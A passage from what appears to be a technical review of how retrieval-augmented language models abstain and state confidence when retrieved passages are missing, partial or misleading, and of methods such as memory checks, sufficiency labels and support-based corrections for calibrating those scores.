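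One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without that model, the average fell by 2.5 points. Search therefore made most of these models slightly less likely to decline, a much smaller effect than the paper's emphasis on harm suggests.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered more. Xie and colleagues used a model to sort these documents into those that supported an answer and those that indicated the question had none. Six models declined to answer 16% to 20% of the time when they had found only documents supporting an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when they had found only documents indicating there was none. Part of that gap may arise because searches on obviously unanswerable questions also return more documents explaining why they have no answer. When the researchers added ten documents per question indicating that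 it had no answer to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search often failed to rank them highly.

### Questions with part of an answer

Real searches often return passages that answer only part of a question. Joren and colleagues label such passages insufficient, but a good reply would answer the part that the passages cover and decline to answer the rest.

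*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with 30 cases, each with a three-part question. One question is whether a UK visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether family members have cover. In one case, the reference text says that the applicant must pay and that the family has the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. The text therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for any of them, although a reader could easily conclude that it is.

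With no instruction about how to use the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding an instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above" reduced those rates to 0% and 6%. Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the text did contain, while Haiku withheld none.

In most of the remaining mistakes, the models overstated the text. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Counting refusals would miss this form of overconfidence. With the instruction, 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or strengthened claim. These figures rose to 17% and 19% when a stronger model judged the same answers, so the true rate is uncertain. The study is also a small pilot, and one person wrote all the cases.

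*LIT-RAGBench (2026)* found that most models declined when a passage was incomplete, but they often invented an answer if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed enough to answer it. Some models also declined when they had enough information, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so on 12% of questions.

### One planted error

None of these experiments tests the same questions with missing and misleading evidence. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, did this with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt contains five passages, in one of four conditions:

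- *Supporting*: the question's one or two supporting passages, repeated to fill all five places.
- *Degraded*: three places for supporting passages and two for related passages that the search ranked highly.
- *Missing*: five related passages without the answer.
- *Misleading*: one supporting passage edited to give a wrong answer, and four related passages.

For the misleading condition, a program replaced the correct answer with something of the same type. For example, one passage identified the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" as Tami Lynn, and the edited version named Anne Archer. The program found a usable replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Of 200 edits checked, 13% were obviously broken, but leaving those out slightly strengthened the main result.

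Setiawan compared five policies for deciding when to answer. The first only told the model to answer from the context. The second added a rule to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The third told the model to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient. The last two applied the abstention rule and then compared the result with the model's answer from memory.

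The table averages the results over the three models and two question sets. "Known" questions are those a model got right with supporting passages under the abstention rule, so this rule scores zero in the last column by definition.

| Policy | Answered: missing | Answered: misleading | Answered: supporting | Known questions declined: supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
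| Abstention rule | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With the abstention rule, no model answered more than 1% of the questions on either set when the evidence was missing. One misleading passage raised the average share of questions answered to 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and about 3% were right. The rest were wrong in other ways, although some may have repeated part of the planted name, which the scoring didn't count as a repeat. Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly.

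The 41.6% is an average across two question sets with very different results. With the abstention rule, the models answered an average of 62.9% of the misleading prompts on Natural Questions and 20.3% on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name often disrupts the chain of facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the error easier to notice.

A simpler explanation is that HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles, but the misleading prompt includes an edited version of only one supporting passage and leaves out the other. In many cases, the passages probably don't contain enough information for any answer, so the model should decline under the abstention rule. The Natural Questions result is therefore a better guide to what happens when a single passage actually supports a wrong answer.

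### How sure the models were

The models in GRAB-RAG also stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with every response. An appendix gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the models and question sets:

| Policy | Supporting | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| Abstention rule | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.692 | 0.739 |
| Reasoning first | 0.439 | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.604 |
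| Conflict check | 0.141 | 0.142 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| Entailment check | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.950 | 0.947 |

These figures are easy to misread as overconfidence. Setiawan counts a refusal as correct in the missing and misleading conditions, so a model that declines and reports 0% confidence counts as right but extremely unsure. The calculation uses the midpoint of each confidence bin, which is 0.05 for the lowest. A correct refusal in that bin therefore adds an error of

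|1 − 0.05| = 0.95

When evidence was missing, both memory checks correctly declined nearly every question. They still got this score, the worst for calibration in the table, because they set confidence to zero for each refusal.

The same arithmetic shows that the models mostly stated confidence above 90% in their wrong answers. With a misleading passage, the conflict check declined 86.7% of questions, each adding an error of up to 0.95, and answered the other 13.3%. All of those answers count as wrong. For the total to reach 0.948, they must have had an average error of about 0.93.

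Misleading passages mainly changed whether the models answered. Setiawan concludes that misleading context makes models sure of their wrong answers, but the models were also sure without any passages. When they answered from memory, their stated confidence averaged 91.4%, even though they got only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition right that way. They seem to state high confidence whenever they answer.

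Another measure tests whether higher confidence goes with correct behaviour. It ranks the responses from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages those rates. A lower score is better. The five policies scored between 0.430 and 0.452, so neither the reasoning prompt nor the memory checks made confidence much more useful for ranking correct responses above wrong ones.

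### Checking the passages against memory

In the conflict check, the system asks the model the question again without the passages. If the model declines or is less than 50% confident, the system keeps the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, it compares the wording of the two answers and declines unless they nearly match.

This reduced the models' answer rate on misleading prompts from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected half the questions that the models would have answered correctly with supporting passages. The main problem was the models' memories, because a confident wrong answer from memory conflicts with a correct passage just as a right answer conflicts with a false one. The 50% cutoff did little to help, because the models' confidence in their answers from memory was nearly always well above it.

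The conflict check also does little for a model that usually declines to answer without passages. Phi declined 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, and the check only reduced the share of misleading prompts it answered from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The entailment check uses a separate language model to judge whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. It is less sensitive to differences in wording and rejected 31% of the known questions instead of 50%, but with degraded context it rejected 51.4%. Setiawan thinks the checking model may treat passages that lack the answer as contradictions. The check also fails when the answer from memory is already the planted error, because the passage then supports that answer.

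To see how much poor memory contributed to the refusals of known questions, Setiawan repeated the entailment check for Llama on Natural Questions, using the true answer in place of the remembered one. The share of known questions declined with supporting passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading prompts answered barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. No working system has the true answer, and Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tests rather than methods to deploy. But the result suggests that comparing passages with a reliable second source could work much better than comparing them with a small model's memory.

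### Is repeating the passage an error?

The first three policies told the models to answer using only the provided context. If the only relevant passage names Anne Archer as the singer, a model that answers "Anne Archer" is following its instructions. The abstention rule doesn't change this, because it applies when the context lacks information, and a false passage can contain enough information to answer the question. The context in this example is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

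GRAB-RAG nevertheless counts every answer to a misleading prompt as a failure, even a correct one from memory. This is reasonable for judging a whole system, since the user nearly always gets a wrong answer, but less so for testing whether the model made a mistake. A model that declined because it thought the passage was false would be using knowledge that its prompt told it not to use. Setiawan partly agrees, describing prompt-based abstention as a check on whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

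The stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way, because the prompt didn't specify what the "confidence" number referred to. A model could reasonably give 95% confidence that the passages name Anne Archer and much lower confidence that she sang the song. Asking for both numbers would show whether the models could distinguish between the two claims.

Letting the models use their memory would make the test fairer, but it might not improve the results much, because they knew few of the answers and usually had nothing to compare the passage with. The models could still use general knowledge to spot some of the edits, such as one that names the Pakistan Navy as a broadcaster. Setiawan also cites earlier work in which prompts that encouraged scepticism protected capable models better than weak ones.

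Models would have better grounds to decline if a passage supporting the correct answer appeared beside the misleading one. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the passages contradicted each other, and a careful reader could notice this without knowing the subject. Llama-3.1-8B still stated high confidence, which is a clearer failure than repeating the only answer the passages provide.

### How much the prompt explains

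Prompt wording probably explains much of the disagreement about missing evidence. Xie and colleagues tested three prompt changes on six models that could search. Telling the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%. Having them first assess whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%, and showing them examples of good refusals raised it to 63.4%. Each change lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. All three gains were larger than the average loss of about 6 points from adding search.

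Stricter wording can also make models decline too often. When Thakur and colleagues used another benchmark's prompt, which restricted models to the retrieved text, the models declined many questions they should have answered. In GRAB-RAG, the abstention rule caused 378 refusals on questions that the models had answered without it, using supporting passages. Just over half of those earlier answers were wrong, at least under exact matching, so the rule removed almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

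The models answered 0.3% of the questions when the evidence was missing and 41.6% when a single passage was changed to a misleading one. The questions and the abstention rule were identical in both conditions, so the difference came from the changed passage rather than the wording.

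## Why would a passage raise confidence more than it should?

There are five main explanations for why a passage raises a model's confidence more than it should. More than one could be true, and some apply only to certain measures of confidence.

| Explanation | Confidence it could raise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supplies names to copy | Token-level and sampling-based | Experiments on copying inside small models |
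| Repeated samples read the same passage | Sampling-based | Direct experiments |
| Prompts and training data presume that the passage has the answer | All three kinds | Experiments on prompts, conjecture about training data |
| Models judge a passage by its topic, not its credibility | All three kinds | Experiments with mixed results |
| More text raises confidence whatever its content | All three kinds | One direct experiment in mathematics, contrary results elsewhere |

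### How much confidence a passage justifies

Suppose a passage gives Kang's home planet as Omicron Persei 8. Let r be the model's trust in the passage, expressed as a probability, and let m be the probability that the model would give the same answer from memory. Its confidence in the copied answer is then

confidence = r + (1 − r) × m

Suppose a model gives an answer a 5% chance of being right before it reads a passage supporting that answer. If the model assumes that 95% of retrieved passages are reliable, it reports a confidence of about 95%. If only 60% of the search system's passages are reliable, the warranted confidence is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 62%. The first term covers reliable passages, and the second covers worthless passages whose answer happens to be right. The model's confidence therefore rises by 90 percentage points when it should rise by 57.

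The calculation assumes that the model's memory is calibrated and that an unreliable passage carries no information. If the unreliable 40% of passages were all false instead, the warranted confidence would be 0.60. The calculation also uses the same r for every question, whereas a careful reader would trust a passage less if it contradicted something they knew well. It doesn't apply to passages that state no answer, such as a sourdough recipe.

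Presumptuous prompts and a bias toward on-topic text might make r too high. Copying and shared passages could raise a confidence score even if the model never estimated r. If length alone matters, even the recipe could raise confidence.

### Names to copy

A model answering from memory might spread its probability over several planets. If a passage mentions only one or two of them and the model tends to copy, most of the probability moves to those names. Token-level confidence then rises, and repeated samples agree more often.

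*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism that language models use to copy earlier text. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier place where the current text appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. If a passage contained "Kang comes from Omicron Persei 8", such a head would raise the probability of "Omicron" after the model wrote "Kang comes from".

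Other components suppress copying. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads that, for example, make a model less likely to repeat "love" after "All's fair in love and". These heads improve calibration overall.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied "entropy neurons", which change how widely a model spreads its probability but have little effect on which tokens it ranks highest. When GPT-2 Small, a very small early model, processed a sequence for the second time, it became highly confident about each next token, and the entropy neurons partly offset this. When the researchers held the neurons at their average activity from the first pass, entropy fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became even more confident. The experiment used word-for-word repetition, which encourages copying much more strongly than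 an ordinary retrieved passage does.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to retrieval. They gave models false statements followed by a cue to repeat them, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", then replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average. In Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's memory switched to copying the statement, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% switched.

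So these neurons do restrain copying, but they determine only a small share of answers. Of the answers Phi-1.5 had given from memory, 99.5% stayed the same. The experiment recorded each model's answers but not its confidence.

Researchers have had difficulty finding the components that settle a conflict between a model's training and its prompt. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads", which bring in what the model learned in training, and "context heads", which bring in what the prompt contains, and located the conflict where the two streams of information meet. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) studies the same competition in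 a two-layer model that learns both to recall facts and to copy.

Copying doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Phi-3.5's confidence rose by 28 points when it read three passages about other medical questions. Some of those passages may have happened to mention one of the four answer options, giving the model something to copy, but probably not often enough to explain a rise that large.

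### Many samples, one passage

Sampling-based confidence treats agreement among a model's sampled answers as evidence that the answer is correct. If the samples agree because they all draw on the same retrieved passage, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the passage itself.

Suppose a search returns a wrong passage for 40% of questions, and the model copies the passage's answer 95% of the time. Five samples will all copy it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, whether the passage is right or wrong. When they do, confidence measured by agreement among the samples is 100%, but the chance that the answer is right is still 60%, because unanimity is equally common with right and wrong passages.

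Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, puts the same point in a formula:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, passages) × P(passages | question)

The sum covers every set of passages the search might return. If the search nearly always returns the same set, resampling the answer samples only the first factor, the model's variation in wording and choice, so it can't reveal an error in the search.

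In one of Julka's examples, the model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search focused on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

Julka measured how common such unanimous errors were across six sets of questions. With an ordinary search that matches passages by meaning, 59% of wrong answers showed no disagreement across five samples. The figure was 42% with a system that searched a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts linking people, places and things. Agreement was also almost unrelated to whether the passages supported the answer, with a correlation of 0.03.

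Some of those errors were mistakes the model repeated from memory when the graph search returned nothing, so Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on errors from shared passages. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models can agree on wrong answers for other reasons. When a frontier model's samples agreed at least 80% of the time on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of its confident errors recurred under different prompts and even in models from other companies. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns that samples share the same knowledge and prompt assumptions.

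A shared false passage can produce even stronger agreement, and using different models doesn't help much if they all read the same thing. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences against planted text, three models from three companies read uniformly poisoned passages. Their agreement score was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time.

If shared passages cause the agreement, giving each sample different passages should reduce agreement on wrong answers more than on right ones. *CQC-RAG* (2026) builds on this idea by rewording the query and checking whether the answer stays the same. But shared passages would explain only confidence measured by sampling, not why a model would write "95%" next to a single answer.

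### Prompts that presume an answer

Many retrieval prompts tell the model to answer from the passages, which implies that r is close to 1. If these instructions determine how much a model relies on a passage, changing them should change the answer even when the passage stays the same.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on five models, using questions from PopQA. Each model read one sentence that stated a wrong answer. The first prompt contained only that sentence and the question. The second told the model to use only the document. The third told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer from the sentence.

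| Model | No instruction | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% |

With no instruction, most of the models behaved almost as if the prompt had told them to ignore their own knowledge. They gave up many right answers, since GPT-5.5 had answered 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence and Claude 52%. GPT-5.5 repeated the false sentence almost as often on questions about the most famous subjects (98.7%) as on the most obscure (99.3%), whereas a careful reader would have trusted the sentence less when the subject was famous.

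The third instruction both told the models which source to use and warned them about errors, and either change might account for the effect. The study measured answers, not confidence, so it supports the idea that prompts set r but doesn't show that they inflate the confidence a model reports.

The form of the conversation also mattered. When GPT-5.5 had already answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, it switched its answer 84.0% of the time. Here the subject's fame did make a difference. The model switched on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of questions about famous ones.

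Earlier experiments on conflicts between memory and context seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how the false passages were made. Swapping one name in a real passage leaves other details that still fit the original answer, while a passage written from scratch has no such details. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata's own experiment didn't compare the two methods. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites other studies in which large models trusted their memory too much and rejected evidence that contradicted it, so r can also be too low.

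Training also seems to encourage reliance on the passage. Yeh and Li compared two versions of Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions that the model could answer from memory. Given a related passage without the answer, the base version still answered 79.5% correctly and 15.8% incorrectly. The instruction-tuned version answered only 8.5% correctly and 29.7% incorrectly, and declined the rest. It seems to have learned to look for the answer only in the passage. This usually led to a refusal, but it also nearly doubled the share of wrong answers.

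Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) speculate in *From Evidence to Belief* that models learn mostly from books and filtered web pages, where explanations tend to be sound, so they rarely encounter evidence that is false or right only by luck. They didn't vary the training data to test this.

### Topic and credibility

If a model weighs passages by how well they match the question, as a search system does, it will rely on most search results, whether or not they are true. If this explanation is right, the model's confidence should depend on a passage's topic and hardly at all on signs of its reliability.

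*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models web pages that took opposite sides on 238 contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

Yeh and Li's analysis of internal activations also fits this explanation. They recorded the numbers that represent the whole prompt inside Llama 4 Scout just before it answers, and compared them at different layers. Prompts with random passages had separated from the others by layer 23. Prompts with supporting and related passages stayed mixed together until about layer 35, and didn't separate completely even at the end. The model appears to distinguish off-topic passages early, but to be less able to distinguish on-topic passages that contain the answer from those that don't. These passages differed in usefulness,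 though, and the experiment didn't include passages that differed in credibility.

Kim and colleagues tested credibility, and their results count against the explanation. They wrote pairs of passages for science questions, both containing the right answer but differing in credibility. For example, one cited a reputable authority and the other an anonymous online post, or one described a controlled experiment and the other a witness's observation. With the more credible passage, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence (p = 0.015) and their sampled answers were more consistent (p = 0.038), but token-level confidence didn't rise reliably. These models therefore responded to signs of credibility, at least when the signs were explicit.

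But the models' accuracy didn't always rise with their confidence. Both models were more confident and less accurate with the authoritative source than with the anonymous one. A false passage labeled with a good source could therefore raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer.

In the same study, text that fit the question perfectly clearly inflated one model's confidence. GPT-3.5 answered school mathematics problems with no help, then with a worked solution that contained errors. Its average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly with the faulty solutions, from 92% to 88%, so the effect wasn't general even among models from the same company.

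### The amount of text

The simplest explanation is that any additional text raises confidence, but it also has the most contradictory evidence. It would explain the rise Liu and colleagues saw when they put recipes beside a good passage.

The best evidence that irrelevant text can raise a model's confidence comes from Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev's *Reasoning Shift* (2026). They had Qwen3-32B work through mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens of its reasoning, and asked how confident it was in its solution so far. Then they asked again about the same reasoning, with extracts from Shakespeare's plays placed before the problem. The model gave the highest possible confidence in 62.0% of cases with no extract, 68.0% with 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) and 90.4% with about 16,000 tokens. Since the reasoning was identical, the added text must have caused the rise.

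The Shakespeare extracts also made the model check its work less. When the researchers let it continue for another 64 tokens, it finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no extract and 46% with the longest one. It also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. Its comments on the Shakespeare were brief and dismissive, so the text affected the model even though it had recognised the text as irrelevant.

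Rodionov and colleagues don't know what in the model causes this effect. They also studied mathematics problems, where the model reasons at length and no passage could contain the answer.

On factual questions, adding an unrelated passage mostly lowers confidence, which should not happen if length alone raises it. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a passage written for a different science question, its stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-4o's fell from 93% to 86%. Text from an entirely different field had less effect.

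In the medical tests by Ozaki and colleagues, Llama 2 70B was also no more confident with three irrelevant passages than with none. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Greek, confidence barely correlated with question length. This is weak evidence about passages, because the extra text in a longer question usually serves a purpose.

The experiments' different baselines may explain part of the conflict. GPT-3.5 read only an irrelevant passage, which may have been a sign that the search had failed. Qwen3-32B already had most of a solution, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested already had a supporting passage. Extra text might raise confidence mainly when the model already has an answer it rates highly, but none of these experiments tested that.

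### Why disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong

False passages often contradict what the model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) shows why measuring this contradiction and lowering r when it is large doesn't work.

The GRACE benchmark tests a model on the same question with four different sets of facts from a knowledge graph. The first set is correct, the second lacks a fact needed for the answer, the third replaces the needed facts with wrong ones, and the fourth contains both the right and wrong versions. Because the question and the model's stored knowledge stay the same, any difference in the answers must come from the facts provided.

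To measure disagreement, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the facts, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With p and q for the two sets of probabilities and M for their average, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ × KL(p, M) + ½ × KL(q, M)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that memory gives Rigel VII 90% and Omicron Persei 8 10%, and that a misleading passage reverses those figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the divergence is 0.53. Now suppose that memory favours Omicron Persei 8 and a correct passage favours Rigel VII. The divergence is again 0.53, because swapping p and q doesn't change the formula. The first model should keep its answer and the second should abandon it, but the measurement is the same.

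The experiment confirmed this on Llama-3.1-8B. Divergence averaged 0.069 higher when the facts were wrong, so it helped detect a conflict. But among questions with wrong facts, it averaged 0.375 when the model had learned the right answer and 0.367 when it hadn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

A method that relies on divergence can therefore do harm. AdaCAD shifts a model's probabilities towards the retrieved text, and shifts them further when the divergence is larger. Pham and Tran tested it on questions that Llama could answer from memory, but gave Llama wrong facts. Without AdaCAD, Llama answered 19.9% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer most of the rest. With AdaCAD, it answered 69.7% incorrectly. When the facts were correct, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method they tested.

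Choosing between the sources takes two other things, which Pham and Tran set out using Bayes' rule:

log odds that the passage is right = log prior odds + log strength of evidence

When a passage and the model's memory disagree, the prior odds that the passage is right rather than memory depend on how often each source is right in that system, which can't be learned from a single question. Evidence changes those odds only if it is more likely when one source is right than when the other is. The disagreement itself is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds.

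Models may have more knowledge to question a passage than their answers suggest. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was given wrong facts alongside questions it could answer from memory, it answered only 8.2% correctly, even though its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When it first wrote notes on what it knew about the facts and then used them to answer, it got 67.0% right. For Llama, the notes raised accuracy from 12.0% to 32.2%. Much of the problem was that the models deferred to the text even when they knew enough to question it.

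Obvious errors misled Qwen too. The program that generated the wrong facts often used George Washington as a default, and in one case listed him among the children of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Qwen's score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −73.3 on the George Washington questions and −61.7 on the others. There were only 101 George Washington questions, so the gap may be chance, but there is no sign that Qwen did better when the errors were absurd.

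Pham and Tran's own system adds a setting, π, for how often the retrieved facts are right. They trained it on data where that was true a quarter of the time, and it adjusts the probability P of any answer taken from the facts as follows:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If the system gives a copied answer a probability of 0.50 and the user sets π to 0.60, the adjusted probability is 0.82.

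With Qwen, the system's expected calibration error was 0.029 when π matched the true share of correct facts, and the error grew steadily as π moved away from that share. This is the best direct evidence that a wrong assumption about the reliability of retrieved text can by itself produce miscalibrated confidence. However, it comes from a purpose-built system rather than a model's ordinary answers, and the result didn't carry over to other kinds of text. On passages from another benchmark, the system gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

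## Can a confidence score be corrected by checking the passages?

Checking the passages helps when they don't support the model's answer, because a separate program can detect this and lower the confidence score. It doesn't help when a passage supports a wrong answer, unless the program also uses other information, such as what the model would have answered from memory.

Several research groups have built such programs. They leave the answering model unchanged, so a developer can add one to a model that someone else trained.

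### Multiplying uncertainty by a measure of support

Soudani and colleagues used their five axioms to derive a correction for uncertainty scores. It multiplies the model's uncertainty by a number that is well below 1 if the retrieved text supports the answer and slightly above 1 if it doesn't:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × U

α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, q, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, q, r₂)

The symbols have these meanings:

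- q is the question and c is the retrieved text.
- r₁ is the model's answer from memory, and r₂ is its answer after reading c.
- U is the model's uncertainty about r₂, from a measure such as semantic entropy.
- E(r₁, r₂) runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the two answers mean the same thing. A small model that judges entailment supplies it.
- R(c, q, r) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the text supports r as an answer to q.
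- k₁ to k₄ are constants.

The researchers chose the constants by trying many combinations on 300 validation questions per dataset. In their best version, k₁ and k₂ are both 0.05, k₃ is 0.90 and k₄ is 1.20. The correction therefore depends almost entirely on whether the text supports the final answer.

Suppose a model answers from memory that Kang comes from Omicron Persei 8. It then reads a passage that gives his home as Rigel VII and changes its answer to match, with an uncertainty of 2.0. The two answers differ and the passage supports only the new one, so E is 0, R is 0 for the old answer and R is 1 for the new one:

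α = 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.90) × 2.0 = 0.6

If the model had kept "Omicron Persei 8" despite the passage, E would be 1 and both values of R would be 0:

α = 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05) × 2.0 = 2.3

Soudani and colleagues tried three ways to measure R. The first counts the answer's tokens that the passage made noticeably more or less likely. The second uses the entailment model. The third uses MiniCheck, a model other researchers trained to check whether a text supports a statement. The table shows how well semantic entropy separated Llama2-chat's right and wrong answers, measured by AUROC, when the model was given Contriever's passages.

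| Measure of support | NQ-open | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.638 |
| Effect on token probabilities | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.626 |
| Entailment model | 0.698 | 0.747 | 0.679 |
| MiniCheck | 0.759 | 0.798 | 0.725 |

Using MiniCheck to check the passages raised AUROC by 0.027 to 0.098 for all four uncertainty measures on all three datasets. The passages' effect on token probabilities was a poor substitute for this check, probably because a passage can change a model's wording without supporting what the model says.

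These results concern ranking, although the researchers call their formula a calibration function. The corrected score is still an entropy or a count of distinct answers, and it would need another step to become a probability that a user could interpret.

Most of the gains probably come from lowering uncertainty on supported answers, which are more likely to be right. Fixing the failures that motivated the axioms contributes less, because the formula can raise uncertainty by at most 20%. On PopQA questions where Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer, its average eigenvalue score had fallen from 2.09 to 1.27, and a 20% increase would only bring it back to 1.53. After the correction with MiniCheck, the score rose as it should on 25% of those questions, compared with 7% before. For semantic entropy on NQ-open, that share fell from 34% to 33%, but AUROC still improved by 0.084.

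Now suppose the passage is false. The model correctly answers "Rigel VII" from memory, then reads that Kang comes from Omicron Persei 8 and changes its answer. E is 0, and R is 0 for the old answer and 1 for the new one, just as when the passage corrected a mistake. The formula again cuts uncertainty from 2.0 to 0.6, even though the new answer is wrong. If the model had kept its right answer, the formula would have raised its uncertainty to 2.3.

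No choice of constants would solve this, because the support values and the comparison of answers are the same in both cases, so the multiplier must be the same too. The formula relies on the axioms' assumption that the passages are true.

### Adding a label for sufficient context

To keep some of the right answers that models give with insufficient context, Joren and colleagues combined their sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns how much weight to give each input. Written for the chance that an answer is right, it has this form:

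P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficient

The label is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. With invented weights of −2 for b₀, 3 for b₁ and 1 for b₂, an answer with 60% confidence would have a 45% chance of being right if the context is insufficient and a 69% chance if it is sufficient. A system that requires at least a 60% chance of being right would give the answer only in the second case.

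To measure confidence in proprietary models, the researchers asked each model for its two most likely answers and their probabilities, then kept the more likely answer. For open models, they used P(True), which samples 20 answers and has the model judge correctness five times. That takes at least 25 calls per question, or 120 if the model judges every sampled answer five times.

The sufficiency labels came from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model for rating text. It is cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Pro but agreed with human labels on 88% of test cases, compared with Gemini's 93%. FLAMe can't process long inputs, so the researchers split the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any piece was.

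Joren and colleagues then compared accuracy at different levels of coverage, the share of questions the system answers. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B's answers by more than 10% when the system gave only its safest answers. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

The label didn't help Gemma on Musique, where the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and the researchers suggest that its confidence already identified most of the predictable errors.

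Splitting the context into pieces may have contributed. A Musique question requires two to four facts. If those facts fall in different pieces, FLAMe can reject every piece even though the whole context is sufficient.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, tried to solve this problem of combining passages. Their system checks a particular answer, whereas Joren and colleagues label the context without reference to one. A small model first estimates whether each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. A logistic regression then combines those estimates, using features such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of conflict. It classifies the evidence as supporting, refuting or insufficient, and the system answers only if the evidence is supporting and the score is high enough:

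score = P(supported) − β × uncertainty

Here β is a constant that sets how heavily the system penalises uncertainty and conflict among the passages.

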